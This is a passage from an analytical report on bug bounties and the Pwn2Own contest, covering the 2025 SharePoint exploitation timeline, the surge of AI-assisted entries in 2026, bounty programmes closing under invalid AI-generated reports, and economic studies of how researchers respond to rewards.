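Flaws in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing product, passed through the same Berlin contest as those in Redis and the NVIDIA products. SharePoint is not AI infrastructure, but its flaws show how the process can go wrong. ZDI had offered $100,000 for an attack on it. Claims Journal's *Microsoft Knew of SharePoint Security Flaw But Failed to Effectively Patch It* (2025) reported that a researcher from Viettel, a telecommunications company operated by Vietnam's military, demonstrated one and named it ToolShell. The attack combined a login bypass (CVE-2025-49706) with a remote code execution flaw (CVE-2025-49704).

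| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 15–17 May | Viettel demonstrates the attack during the contest |
| 29 May | ZDI formally reports the login bypass to Microsoft |
| 24 June, 3 July and 7 July | Microsoft tells its security partners about the flaws |
| 7 July | Earliest attempted attacks that Microsoft has identified |
| 8 July | Microsoft releases patches |
| 18 July | Eye Security reports attacks that get around the patches, and one group begins deploying ransomware |
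| 19–22 July | Microsoft warns customers and issues new fixes |

The reporting date comes from the Zero Day Initiative's *(Pwn2Own) Microsoft SharePoint ToolPane Authentication Bypass Vulnerability* (2025). Childs gave the dates of the partner notices to Reuters, and the IT blog BornCity relayed them. Microsoft's *Disrupting active exploitation of on-premises SharePoint vulnerabilities* (2025) named three China-based groups that were using the flaws. Microsoft tracks two of them, Linen Typhoon and Violet Typhoon, as state actors and linked the third, Storm-2603, to the ransomware. Eye Security, a Dutch company, said the attackers had breached at least 400 governments and businesses, according to The Record's *Three hacking groups, two vulnerabilities and all eyes on China*.

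The attempts on 7 July came a day before the patch, so the attackers couldn't have found the flaw by comparing the program before and after patching, as attackers often do. In an interview quoted in Slashdot's *Did a Vendor's Leak Help Attackers Exploit Microsoft's SharePoint Servers*, Childs said that "a leak happened here somewhere." Suspicion fell on the Microsoft Active Protections Program, through which Microsoft gives security companies early details so that they can prepare defences. The program sent its first notice two weeks before the patch. Some members were Chinese companies, and The Record noted that Chinese law requires organisations to report new vulnerabilities to the government.

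Nobody has publicly confirmed such a leak. By July, staff at Viettel, ZDI, Trend Micro and Microsoft had also known the details for weeks, and an investigator would have to rule out all of these organisations, including Childs's employer. The attackers might instead have found the flaws themselves. The security company Sophos traced Storm-2603's attacks on SharePoint back to at least April 2025, though the earlier ones used different flaws.

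However, it seems unlikely that all three groups independently found the same pair of flaws at the same time. STAR Labs' *SharePoint Pre-Auth RCE chain* (2023) describes an earlier Pwn2Own attack on SharePoint that took nearly a year to develop and also began with a login bypass. One group could have found the flaws and shared them, or all three could have received them from a common source.

Even if the leak came from Microsoft's partner programme, it could have happened without a contest, because Microsoft could have sent its partners the same details after an ordinary bounty report. The contest offered a prize that may have led Viettel to look for the flaws, and it showed publicly, seven weeks before the patch, that SharePoint could be exploited. If Viettel had not looked, the attackers might never have had these flaws, or they might have found them without Microsoft knowing the flaws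 existed.

The incomplete patch made the damage worse. Microsoft assigned CVE-2025-53770 and CVE-2025-53771 to related flaws that let attackers bypass it. ZDI credited the Viettel contestants with reporting CVE-2025-53771 on 24 July, too late to prevent the attacks. By then attackers were already bypassing the patch, and Microsoft had issued new fixes.

Microsoft told customers to install the new updates and replace their servers' cryptographic keys, because attackers had been stealing the keys. In August it said it would restrict several Chinese organisations' access to the partner programme. Trend Micro said that its customers had received filters in May that protected against the attack, so ZDI's early-protection system may have helped those who paid for it. ZDI did not drop SharePoint or shorten the 90-day period afterwards. In May 2026, a member of the DEVCORE team won $100,000 for breaking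 SharePoint again without a login.

### From demonstration to patch

| Product | Class of flaw | Shown in 2025 | First patch | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SharePoint | Login bypass and remote code execution | 15–17 May | 8 July (incomplete) | 52–54 |
| NVIDIA Container Toolkit | Unrestricted environment variables | 17 May | 15 July | 59 |
| Triton (FuzzingLabs's flaw) | Command injection | 16 May | September | 108–137 |
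| Redis | Use-after-free | 16 May | 3 October | 140 |

Two of the four patches took longer than 90 days. The 90-day period may start somewhat later than the demonstration. Wiz dates its report on the Container Toolkit to 17 May, but the Zero Day Initiative's *(Pwn2Own) NVIDIA Container Toolkit Environment Variable Handling Local Privilege Escalation Vulnerability* (2025) gives 5 June as the day the vendor received it. Even if Redis had received its report as late as 5 June, its patch would have been a month overdue. ZDI still held back its Redis advisory until after the patch, so the deadline seems negotiable in practice.

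That flexibility kept the details from being published before Redis users could install a fix, but it left them with an unpatched flaw for longer. The SharePoint case shows the risk of waiting, since attackers were using those flaws less than eight weeks after the contest. Microsoft's patch was the fastest of the four and the only one that failed, though four cases are too few to suggest that speed was the reason.

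All four flaws came from one three-day contest, but their fixes arrived between early July and early October. A count of new CVEs would need to cover about five months after the contest to include them all.

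## The surge of entries in 2026

In May 2026, Pwn2Own filled up for the first time in its 19-year history. STAR Labs had prepared an attack for the Berlin event but found no place on the schedule, and ZDI turned away other researchers who had working exploits. Childs attributed the rush to AI tools, which researchers were using to find flaws and write their entry paperwork.

### Berlin runs out of room

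In an interview for Security Point Break's *Pwn2Own Finds an AI Problem of Its Own* (2026), Childs said that submissions to ZDI's programme had risen 450% in a year and that close to 100 contest entries had arrived in the 72 hours before registration closed on 7 May. ZDI had expected the AI targets to be popular but was "clearly incorrect about the rate of late entries", he said. Trend Micro confirmed that ZDI closed registration early because the schedule was full.

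The 450% figure apparently covers all submissions to ZDI, including ordinary reports, so contest entries may have grown by more or less than that. It also includes submissions that are not real flaws. Childs said ZDI now uses AI agents to filter out poor submissions, so that an analyst looks at 20 cases instead of 1,000, though those numbers were probably only meant to illustrate the scale. Childs did not say how often the filter discards a valid report.

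Contest entries are harder to filter because somebody has to watch them work. Each one needs a prepared machine and up to half an hour of attempts, and ZDI's staff then go through the flaws with the contestant. Childs's posts from Berlin list 49 entries over three days, or about 16 a day. At that pace, the late entries alone would have needed about six more days. They might also have strained the budget, though ZDI mentioned only the lack of space. ZDI paid an average of about $26,500 per listed entry, so another 100 could have cost up to $2.6 million. The total would probably have been much lower, because later successes and collisions earn smaller payments.

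AI tools were probably not the only cause. ZDI had also more than doubled the number of AI targets since 2025, and many of them turned out to be easy to exploit. But several standing bounties that had added no new targets were overwhelmed in the same months, which supports Childs's explanation.

ZDI has not published the number of researchers it rejected. Security Point Break repeated AwesomeAgents.ai's count of more than 150 but said it had not verified the figure. This count is hard to compare with the number of entries because one researcher can prepare several entries and a team can share one. The rejected researchers were not all latecomers. According to Hackread's *Pwn2Own Berlin 2026 Hits Capacity as Rejected Hackers Release 0-Days* (2026), a researcher known as RyotaK spent three weeks trying to register before learning that the contest was full.

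Some of the places ZDI gave out went unused. Trend Micro reported more withdrawals than expected and declined to speculate about the reasons, but the reason is known for at least a few of them.

### The Firefox patch

The researcher ggwhyp had prepared an attack on Firefox that used a web page to run code on Windows. ZDI rejected the entry, and ggwhyp reported the flaws to Mozilla. On 12 May, two days before the contest opened, Mozilla (2026) released Firefox 150.0.3 with five security fixes. It credited ggwhyp with reporting four of the flaws, a sandbox escape and three in the JavaScript engine, and rated all four as high impact. Childs confirmed that the update had eliminated other Firefox entries from the contest.

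This is the best documented consequence of the rejections, since ggwhyp, Mozilla and ZDI have each confirmed part of it. It is also rare evidence of overlap between contestants that the results don't record. The other Firefox attacks presumably relied on at least one of the same flaws. If ZDI had accepted everyone, some of those entries would probably have ended as collisions on stage, but they were never counted.

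Firefox users gained from the rejection. Mozilla had already released the fix by 14 May, the earliest it could have learned of the flaws from the contest. The contestants who lost their entries earned nothing for their work. They may still have known of other flaws that the patch didn't fix, because a browser attack usually chains several. Childs did not say whether they reported those.

Hackread described a wave of "revenge disclosure", in which rejected researchers were giving away their secrets, but the term doesn't fit the Firefox case well. Videos of the attack circulated, but Mozilla told Security Point Break that, to its knowledge, nobody had released the exploit code or was using the flaws in attacks.

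### Rejected attacks on AI software

The evidence about AI infrastructure is weaker. The largest claim is that a group called xchglabs had 86 vulnerabilities ready. Security Point Break listed PyTorch, NVIDIA, Docker, Ollama and LiteLLM among the affected products, while Hackread's list also included KVM, the part of Linux that runs virtual machines. Both wrote that the group was reporting its findings to the vendors, but not how many the vendors had confirmed or fixed. Security Point Break attributed the figure of 86 to the same community tracking as the count of 150.

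Even if all 86 were real, ZDI did not turn away 86 possible wins, because a contestant may enter each target only once and an entry often chains several flaws. PyTorch, a library for building and training models, was not one of the 13 AI targets, so a flaw in it could have won money only as part of an attack on another product. The number is better evidence of how much one group could collect before a contest than of what the contest missed.

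Other reported rejections involve products that hardly appeared on stage. A researcher called desckimh reportedly had working attacks on Ollama and LM Studio, and FuzzingLabs reportedly had one on Oracle's AI database. Ollama and the Oracle database each had a single entry in Berlin, and the Oracle entry failed. If the report about FuzzingLabs is right, the results made the database look safer than it was, because ZDI had given the stage time to other entries.

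STAR Labs's LiteLLM attack is the best supported of these cases because the company published its own account. It also shows that even successful teams were affected in Berlin, where STAR Labs finished second overall with its other entries.

Childs encouraged rejected researchers to report their flaws to the vendor or sell them through ZDI's ordinary programme. If most of them did so, the rejections did the public little harm, and vendors received reports prompted by a prize that ZDI never paid. These reports appear in vendors' advisories without the "Pwn2Own" label that ZDI puts on contest flaws, so a count based on that label would miss them.

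### How contestants used AI tools

After a successful attempt, the contestant explains the attack to ZDI's staff in a private session. A Trend Micro researcher who sat in on some of these sessions for AI products asked the contestants about their use of language models. All had used one somewhere in their work, and nearly all had used one for the white paper that must accompany an exploit. Teams that did not speak English found the models helpful for translation.

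Many contestants had used a coding agent to search for flaws, and everyone reported a high rate of false positives, or suspected flaws that did not exist or did not matter. Others used models mainly to develop the exploit, particularly to hide it from security software on the target machine. Nobody reported using Mythos, a powerful Anthropic model that was not then open to the public, so ordinary tools had been enough for these contestants.

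In its general report on the contest, Trend Micro wrote that most teams had used AI agents and that a small number had worked entirely without AI. The claim that every team used a language model draws on different conversations, so the two accounts don't necessarily conflict. Neither account gives the number of teams interviewed or the questions asked. The private sessions included only people who had just exploited a product, which left out anyone who had used a coding agent and found nothing. The interviews are therefore good evidence that successful contestants commonly use these tools, but they reveal little about how much the tools help.

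The Trend Micro researcher had also tried coding agents and found their methods surprisingly crude. The agents mostly searched the code for particular words, ran short scripts and downloaded related material, without the mathematical tools specialists use to analyse programs. But they worked fast and could read programming languages the researcher knew less well, such as Rust and Go.

A fast tool is useful to a contestant even if it is often wrong, because the contestant can test each suspected flaw on a copy of the product and discard the ones that fail. flex0geek drafted a report claiming that BerriAI published a signing key for LiteLLM but didn't sign its software images. Before sending it, flex0geek checked LiteLLM's documentation, found that the claim was wrong, and built an agent to check future drafts the same way. When someone skips that check, the people who receive the report have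 to do it. Contests largely prevent this because the exploit has to work in front of a judge, but many standing bounties accept reports without a working exploit.

### Standing bounties close or demand more proof

The developers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, ended their bug bounty in January 2026. According to TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*, they said that the rewards had led to abuse and that invalid reports had overwhelmed their small security team. They still accept reports on GitHub but no longer pay for them.

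In March, Google tightened the rules of its bounty for the open-source software it releases. Google complained of reports with hallucinated explanations of how an attacker could trigger a flaw, and said it would require "higher-quality proof". CSO Online's *Stop using AI to submit bug reports, says Google* (2026) described the change more broadly, as a refusal to accept AI-generated reports. Requiring proof makes the sender do the testing, much as a contest does, and nobody has to guess whether a machine wrote the report.

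The stricter rule evidently did not reduce the load enough. On 1 October, Google stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities through this programme, citing a rise in automated submissions, "the vast majority of which are not valid". Google may still accept some of these reports through its cloud bounty, and it promised an update in the first quarter of 2027 (Markovic, 2026, *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*). For months before the pause, Google had praised AI for finding flaws that people had missed (Keverenge, 2026, *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports*). The praise and the pause are compatible, because Google's engineers can test what their own tools find, and if those tools work well, the company has less need to pay outsiders for the same flaws.

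HackerOne gave a different reason for pausing the Internet Bug Bounty, a fund that used donations to reward people for finding flaws in open-source projects. Privacy Guides' *HackerOne Pauses Internet Bug Bounty* (2026) reported the pause in April. Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research* quoted HackerOne as saying that AI was finding flaws faster and across more software, and that the balance between findings and the capacity to fix them had shifted. On this account, even valid reports had become a problem because volunteers could not fix the flaws fast enough.

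Node.js, a widely used system for running JavaScript on servers, had relied on that fund. Node.js' *discontinuing security bug bounties* said that the volunteer project had no budget of its own for rewards but would still accept reports. With huntr's closure in June, open-source projects had lost several sources of bounty payments within a year. Apart from huntr, none of these programmes was specific to AI, but AI infrastructure depends on much of the software they covered. Ollama, for example, is written mostly in Go, one of the languages Google's bounty covered.

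### When flaws are plentiful

The economic models behind bounties and contests mostly concern how large a reward must be to get someone to look for a flaw. In 2026 many people were willing to look, and the organisers ran short of stage time, people to check reports and developers to fix the flaws.

ZDI kept its prizes for the seven AI products that returned in Ireland, although a buyer with too many offers would normally lower the price. A good argument for this is that lower prizes first drive away researchers whose flaws take weeks to find. Researchers with a flaw that an agent found overnight will still enter, and other contestants or the vendor are most likely to find those flaws too. Cutting every prize could therefore leave ZDI with a shorter queue but more collisions. Cutting only the prizes for easy products would avoid some of this, but ZDI would have to know beforehand which products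 are easy.

A refundable deposit would work better against invalid reports. Suppose a programme pays $1,500 for a valid report and keeps a $50 deposit for an invalid one. Someone who sends untested output, of which 2% is valid, would gain an average of $30 per report without the deposit and lose $19 with it. A careful researcher who is right 80% of the time would still gain an average of $1,190. But a programme that keeps the deposits has a reason to call reports invalid, and $50 is a lot of money in some countries. A deposit also wouldn't fix the shortage that HackerOne described, because valid reports would keep arriving.

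Turning researchers away may also discourage them from entering later contests. In the earlier example, an entry against an AI product was worth about $17,300 for two weeks of work. If ZDI admitted only one entry in three, and a rejected attack earned nothing elsewhere, that value would fall to about $5,800. Most researchers preparing for Berlin did not know about this risk. They will allow for it next time, and some may decide not to prepare an entry.

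### Who could enter in Ireland

The Berlin rules had no earnings requirement. For the Irish contest in October 2026, ZDI introduced the minimum of $15,000 in lifetime earnings, from earlier contests or its ordinary programme. It allowed up to ten exceptions for newcomers. ZDI also capped entries at 80 and said it would close registration early if it received that many. Childs said the changes were meant to make the contest fair after the last-minute rush in Berlin, and advised contestants to make contact early.

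The threshold is not very high for people who already compete. A collision on Triton paid $15,000 in 2025, so one partial success could be enough. The threshold still gives ZDI some assurance that an entrant can produce and explain a real exploit, which matters more now that a language model can fill in a convincing registration form.

But ZDI counts only its own payments. A researcher who has earned $100,000 from vendors' bounties, or who finds flaws for a salary and has never sold one, has no more standing than a beginner. Newcomers who sell flaws to ZDI to qualify also add to an ordinary queue that had already grown a lot. The cap also rewards early registration, so contestants have to finish their exploits sooner, which leaves more time in which someone might patch the flaw.

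Entries did not reach the cap. On the eve of the contest, Childs counted "more than 60 entries", compared with 49 in Berlin. ZDI might therefore have had room for more than ten newcomers, unless many entrants withdrew shortly before the draw or the schedule could not have held 80 entries. The schedule does not mark newcomers, so outsiders can't tell how many of the ten places ZDI used.

There is also no clear evidence that the rules concentrated entries among fewer teams. On the first day in Ireland, six teams had 15 of the 21 scheduled entries, or 71%. In Berlin, before the threshold, the six contestants with the most AI entries had 67% of them. The comparison is rough because it covers one day and different products, and the Irish rules also limited each contestant to five entries. Any harm from the threshold will probably appear only after several contests, when the established teams retire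 and fewer people have had the chance to replace them.

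## What studies of bounty payments found

Contests draw too few entries to show how researchers respond to money. Childs counted seven new flaws in AI products at the 2025 Berlin contest. A 20% increase would have meant one or two more, a difference that could easily arise by chance. Standing bounties produce far more data, but the best studies of them cover Google's products, companies that use HackerOne, and two web browsers, not AI infrastructure.

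### Google's reward increase

In July 2024, Google raised the rewards in the main bounty for its own products. It had hardly changed these rewards since 2013. The top payment, for running code on Google's servers, went from $31,337 to $101,010, while rewards for its least important applications stayed almost the same.

Wang, Banchio and colleagues (2025) compared the 18 months before the increase with the six months after it in *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties*. All of them were affiliated with Google Research, which gave them access to unpublished records. The data covered 957 flaws from 487 researchers. The team removed duplicates and counted only reports that Google's reviewers had accepted as vulnerabilities, so an increase in invalid reports could not have inflated the total. For comparison, they used two Google bounties whose rewards had not changed, one for ways to abuse Google's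 services and one for its open-source software. Together, these covered 367 flaws from 199 researchers.

After the increase, Google received an average of 12.9 more flaws a month through the main bounty, a rise of about 37%. A difference that large would appear less than 1% of the time if the true rate had not changed. The comparison bounties rose by about 11%. But reports might have been rising anyway, so Wang and colleagues also fitted separate trend lines to the months before and after July 2024 and measured the jump between them. The jump was about 13 flaws a month, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.5 fewer to 28.6 more. Because this interval includes zero, the evidence for a rise in the total is suggestive but not conclusive.

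The evidence is stronger for the most valuable flaws. An earlier version of the paper gives monthly counts for Tier 0, the applications where a flaw would have global impact. Researchers found about one such flaw every three months before the increase and more than three a month after it, or roughly six in the first 18 months and 20 in the next six. The numbers are small, but the jump appears in the trend lines as well as the averages.

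### What an extra flaw costs

Economists measure this response by the elasticity of supply, the percentage change in the quantity supplied divided by the percentage change in price. Suppose a bounty program pays $10,000 per flaw and receives ten flaws a month, for a total of $100,000, and then doubles the payment. If the elasticity is 0.2, it receives 12 flaws and pays $240,000. The two additional flaws cost $70,000 each, because the program also pays double for the ten it would have received anyway. If the elasticity is 1.34, it receives about 23 flaws, and each additional one costs about $27,500.

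Wang and colleagues' estimates for different kinds of flaw include both of these values.

| Flaws counted | Elasticity, current version | Elasticity, earlier version (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.21 | 0.21 (0.09 to 0.45) |
| High or critical severity | 0.24 | 0.26 (0.08 to 0.65) |
| High merit (reports of exceptional quality) | 1.34 | 2.16 (0.70 to 9.00) |

For Tier 0, the earlier version gave an elasticity of 7.24, with an interval from 2.20 to 32.44. This supports a strong response, but the interval is too wide to estimate its size precisely. The estimate for high-merit reports also fell by more than a third between versions, so it is not a reliable basis for a budget.

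Another weakness of the calculation is that it uses the average amount Google paid per flaw, which depends on what researchers submit as well as on the posted rewards. In the comparison bounties, the average payment rose 76%, from $1,783 to $3,142, although the posted rewards stayed about the same. If better submissions also raised the average at the main bounty, the overall elasticity of 0.21 may understate the response to the posted rewards.

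A low overall figure does fit earlier work. In *Hacking for good*, Sridhar and Ng (2021) estimated an elasticity between 0.1 and 0.2 from HackerOne's records for August 2014 to January 2020. In their model, doubling a company's typical bounty brings in about half an additional valid report each month, compared with the four that the median company receives. They concluded that researchers mostly work for reasons other than money, such as reputation and experience. They could not account for the severity of the flaws or the amount of software each bounty covered, and they thought that omitting severity probably made their estimate too low. Ng worked for HackerOne, which benefits if companies believe that small bounties are enough.

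### Who responded

Wang and colleagues separated researchers who had reported to the main bounty before the increase from those who first reported afterwards. The existing researchers accounted for much of the rise in high-value flaws, even though they found fewer flaws overall than before. They seem to have shifted their effort towards harder targets. The number of newcomers did not clearly rise, but a small group of them was unusually productive and contributed much of the rise in the total number of flaws found.

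Wang and colleagues suggest that researchers fall into two groups. Some come across a flaw while using a Google product and report it if the payment is worth the effort of writing it up. A higher reward doesn't make them come across more flaws. Others are professionals who choose where to spend their working time, so they respond to pay.

The productive newcomers may have been new to bug hunting, may have worked harder because of the rewards, or may have come from other companies' bounty programs. The data can't distinguish between these explanations, and the last one matters most for public policy. If Google outbids another company for an expert's time, Google's products become safer, but the other company may learn of fewer of its own flaws. The number of flaws found across the industry might not change.

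### Threats to the before-and-after comparison

Besides raising rewards in 2024, Google moved its cloud products into a separate bounty with similar rewards that October. Wang and colleagues included both bounties in their main analysis, but the launch of the new one may have attracted attention of its own. When they left out all cloud flaws, 500 flaws from 266 researchers remained, and the total no longer rose, though Tier 0 and high-merit flaws still did. A large grant that Google offered to a few of its top researchers in December could also explain why the total did not rise, since it drew them away from ordinary bounty work.

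Google was also raising other rewards. In April, it increased some payments in its mobile app bounty up to tenfold. By the end of the year, its rewards for the Chrome browser reached $250,000, according to its annual review (Google, 2025). These changes could have drawn people away from the main bounty and hidden part of its response, or made Google more attractive to researchers in general. Wang and colleagues knew of no major reward changes at competing companies, but they could not check every outside bounty or private exploit brokers' offers.

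The number of flaws to find may also have changed, because Google constantly releases new code. In July, Google reorganised its reward table from four groups of applications to five, so some of the jump in Tier 0 could come from how reviewers sorted reports.

Six months is a short period for work that can take months. Wang and colleagues also looked at the period up to September 2025, when the total was still growing but Tier 0 and high-merit flaws had begun to taper off, possibly because researchers had already found the more accessible ones. By then, however, AI tools were spreading, and one of the comparison bounties was no longer a good baseline because it had started to cover AI products.

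Together, these results make it likely that higher top rewards brought Google more of the flaws it most wanted to find. They are weak evidence about the total number of flaws reported, and they do not show whether Google's own engineers would have found the same flaws.

From 27 July 2026, GitHub cut its public bounties by at least half at every severity level. A critical flaw now earns a fixed $10,000, down from $20,000 to $30,000 or more, according to The Hacker News' *GitHub Cuts Public Bug Bounty Payouts, Moves Top Rewards to VIP Tier* (2026). The cut could help test whether money mainly influences professionals. If it does, GitHub should lose few ordinary reports and more of the excellent ones. But GitHub also created an invitation-only tier that pays at least $30,000 for critical flaws, which may keep its best researchers. GitHub (2026) also promised the old rates for anything submitted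 before the change, which gave researchers a reason to hurry. A rush of reports in late July would exaggerate the drop afterwards.

### Why researchers move to new targets

After finding one flaw in a product, a researcher has to decide whether to look for another or go elsewhere. *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow* (Maillart, Zhao and colleagues, 2018) studied this choice using data up to February 2016 on payments from 35 public bounties on HackerOne.

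In the simplest form of the model, each further find is less likely than the last by a constant factor β, below 1, while the reward grows by a factor Λ. The expected payoff is the chance of reaching a given find multiplied by the money earned, and it eventually shrinks if β × Λ is less than 1. If each find is half as likely as the one before, rewards have to double each time to keep a researcher's expected payoff from eventually shrinking.

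Within a single bounty, the real payments did not grow fast enough to offset the falling chance of making more finds. A researcher's total reward rose with the number of finds *k* roughly as *k*^1.40, while the frequency of reaching that number fell as *k*^−1.85. Researchers with ten finds had therefore earned about 25 times as much as those with one, but there were about 70 times fewer of them, so the product of reward and frequency fell to about a third of its value at one find. Across all 35 bounties together, the frequency fell much more slowly, and the product rose by about half. On these numbers, researchers do better by moving between bounties than by exhausting one.

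The frequencies, however, reflect both ability and choice. A researcher who stops after one find may have been unable to find a second, or may have left because a new bounty looked more promising. If researchers leave for new bounties, the argument is partly circular, because their departures lower the payoff that is supposed to explain why they leave. Maillart and colleagues also had no data on how long people spent searching, so they left out the effort involved.

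Their timing data supports the same account more directly. Most bounties had a burst of discoveries within weeks of launch. The weekly number then fell roughly as *t*^−0.4, where *t* is the time since launch, so the tenth week would bring about 40% as many discoveries as the first, and the end of the first year about 20%. But Twitter's bounty received reports at an almost constant rate, and reports to the social network VKontakte peaked months after its bounty opened. Sridhar and Ng later found a similar decline with age in a larger dataset.

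It is less certain that new bounties take researchers away from old ones. In Maillart and colleagues' basic model, each new bounty launched in a month was associated with about 1.2 fewer reports to each existing one. Sridhar and Ng objected that companies may join HackerOne because existing bounties are doing well. But launches would then coincide with busy months, which would hide a loss of reports rather than create the appearance of one. Sridhar and Ng used public data breaches to predict when companies would join, and found no significant effect on existing bounties, but their analysis included private, invitation-only bounties, whose researchers may be less likely to leave.

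The model predicts that when a product joins a contest's target list, researchers will work on it intensively at first, make a few finds each, and then drift to newer targets. Much of the early work would happen unseen in the weeks before the contest. To revive interest, an organiser would need new researchers or new code, and Maillart and colleagues recommended pursuing both. They found that bounties with twice as many researchers had slightly more than twice as many finds, perhaps because each person brings different skills. Entries rose for the AI products that returned to Berlin in 2026, contrary to the predicted drift, but the contest as a whole had attracted many more researchers by then.

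### When two people find the same flaw

The studies of rewards count flaws, but bounties are meant to prevent attacks. Suppose an attack through a flaw would do $2 million of damage. If there is a 2% chance that an attacker would find and use the flaw before it was fixed, reporting it now prevents an expected $40,000 of damage. If the chance is 0.1%, the report prevents an expected $2,000, even though the flaw is just as severe.

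Nobody can directly observe how likely attackers are to find the same flaws as bounty hunters, so researchers look at rediscovery, which happens when a second person independently finds an already reported flaw. If rediscovery almost never happened, attackers would be unlikely to find the flaws that bounty hunters report, and paying for reports would achieve little. Patches might even do harm by pointing attackers to flaws they would otherwise have missed. Frequent rediscovery makes a repair more urgent, but it also means the vendor or an unpaid reporter might soon have found the flaw anyway.

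Atefi, Sivagnanam and colleagues (2023), in *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs*, measured rediscovery in Firefox and in Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome. They collected 25,358 valid reports for Chromium from 2008 to 2022 and 6,066 for Firefox from 2012 to 2022. The table gives the share of flaws that more than one person reported.

| Version affected | Chromium | Firefox |
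|---|---|---|
| Stable, for ordinary users | 8.6% | 9.3% |
| Development, mainly for testers | 4.3% | 12.4% |

Atefi and colleagues concluded that flaws in Chromium's development versions were easier to find than those in stable versions, despite the lower figure for development versions, and that testing removes many of them before most users are exposed. Only 198 outside researchers reported flaws in development versions, compared with 1,297 for stable ones. Developers also fixed the flaws in an average of 12 days instead of 81, so fewer people had much less time to find the same flaw.

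Rediscoveries were most common in the first few days after the original report and then became rare, though some came much later. This suggests that there is a limited pool of easy flaws, which several people find at about the same time, and that other flaws can stay hidden for years, as the 13-year-old error in Redis did. Megatron Bridge probably had some of these easy flaws, since four teams arrived with working attacks on it.

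These rates are much lower than the 39% collision rate among working attacks on AI products in Berlin in 2026, but the two measure different things. An attack counts as a collision even if only one of its flaws was already known, and only to the vendor. Contestants also search a short list of products before the same date. Bounties rarely pay for duplicates, so a researcher who learns that a flaw is already known has little reason to report it, and the browser rates probably miss some overlap as a result.

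Outside researchers found different flaws from the browsers' own staff. In Chromium, the staff most often reported reads or writes outside the bounds of a block of memory, while outsiders most often reported use-after-free errors like the one in Redis. Paying outsiders can therefore uncover flaws that an internal team overlooks, though the comparison doesn't prove that the staff would never have found them.

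It is harder to tell whether bounty hunters find the flaws that attackers use. Atefi and colleagues identified only 37 exploited flaws in Chromium and 18 in Firefox. All 37 Chromium flaws affected stable versions, compared with 79% of the flaws outsiders reported. In Firefox, 62.5% of the exploited flaws were critical, compared with 26% of those outsiders reported. However, memory-limit errors were the most common type of exploited flaw in both browsers, and outsiders reported many of them too.

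The differences fit the idea that attackers concentrate on serious flaws in software people use, and Atefi and colleagues suggested that bounties should steer researchers toward such flaws too. But the sample includes only attacks that somebody noticed. Attackers who stay hidden may prefer other kinds of flaw, and defenders may rate a flaw as more severe once they know someone has exploited it.

### The million-dollar WhatsApp prize

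In 2024, Pwn2Own's Irish contest offered $300,000 for an attack that could run code through WhatsApp without the victim doing anything, but nobody tried. The next year, ZDI raised the prize to $1 million with help from WhatsApp's owner, Meta (Childs, 2025, *Pwn2Own Returns to Ireland with a One Million Dollar WhatsApp Target*).

This time Eugene, a researcher from Team Z3, registered for the full prize. SecurityWeek (2025) reported that ZDI first blamed a delay on travel problems, then said the team had withdrawn because it did not think its research was ready for a public demonstration. WhatsApp later told SecurityWeek that it had received two low-risk flaws and no viable exploit. Childs nevertheless wrote in 2026 that the contest had come "close" to a working attack, and put WhatsApp back on the list.

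This result doesn't establish whether a million-dollar prize motivates researchers. Registrations rose from zero to one, but an elasticity can't be calculated from a starting point of zero. And even if the larger prize had tripled the chance of a working exploit from 5% to 15%, the most likely result would still have been no exploit.

When the size of the prize changed, Meta also became a sponsor and ZDI added smaller prizes for attacks that did not run code. Researchers had less than 12 weeks between the announcement and the contest, which may be too little time to exploit one of the hardest targets in the industry. Anyone who already had such an exploit might have sold it privately instead. A convincing test would need many products whose prizes changed by different amounts, preferably at times unrelated to how difficult the products were to attack.

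### Applying the results to AI infrastructure

Well-paid security teams have worked on Google's products and the two browsers for years, whereas many AI products are only a few years old. Wang and colleagues thought that higher payments had little effect on reports of ordinary flaws at Google partly because researchers were already finding most of the easy ones. In a younger product with many easy flaws left, higher payments might bring in more reports. But such a product may already attract plenty of researchers at existing prize levels, as Codex and Megatron Bridge did in Berlin, in which case a higher prize would add less.

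AI products also change quickly. Sridhar and Ng suggested that reports to a bounty program may decline less as it ages if it adds new code for researchers to examine. Researchers' interest in a product such as LiteLLM might therefore decline more slowly than it has for past programs on HackerOne.

Google also has engineers to check reports and fix the flaws. A volunteer project that received 37% more valid reports might not fix any more flaws than before. HackerOne cited this imbalance between reports and fixes when it paused its open-source fund. For such projects, paying maintainers for repairs, as huntr used to do, might be a better use of some of the money.

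Google pays for each valid new flaw whenever it arrives, but a Pwn2Own prize also depends on getting a place in the contest and on the flaw staying unknown until a fixed date. A cautious researcher therefore values an increase in the prize less than an equal increase in a standing bounty. Google's productive newcomers could also report one flaw after another, while a contestant may enter each target only once. This limits how much a few excellent researchers can add to a contest's results, though they can report their other finds elsewhere.

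Even if Google's elasticities applied to contests, the effect would be hard to detect in the results. Suppose a prize rose 25%, from $40,000 to $50,000, for a target that would have drawn three entries. The expected number of entries would rise to 3.2 with an elasticity of 0.21, or to four with an elasticity of 1.34. One additional entry could just as well come from a team that happened to know the product.

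All of these estimates come from data collected before coding agents became common in vulnerability research. Wang and colleagues ended their main analysis in December 2024 partly for this reason. When searching takes less effort, more people will do it for the same reward, so the response to a higher reward may have changed. Repeating the Google study could help show whether it has, but the repeat would need a new baseline because one of the two comparison programmes, Google's open-source bounty, has stopped accepting product vulnerabilities.

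## Whether contests change the number of disclosed vulnerabilities

Nobody seems to have published a study that isolates a contest's effect on the number of CVEs disclosed afterwards, even for browsers, which were Pwn2Own's main targets for years and whose developers keep detailed public records. Atefi and colleagues used such records to study standing bounties for Chromium and Firefox, but did not compare the periods before and after contests.

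In *Fault Lines in the AI Ecosystem*, a report from ZDI's owner, Trend Micro, Girnus, Ciancaglini and colleagues wrote that vulnerabilities typically surge after Pwn2Own adds a category. They predicted such a surge for AI software in 2026 but gave no figures for earlier categories.

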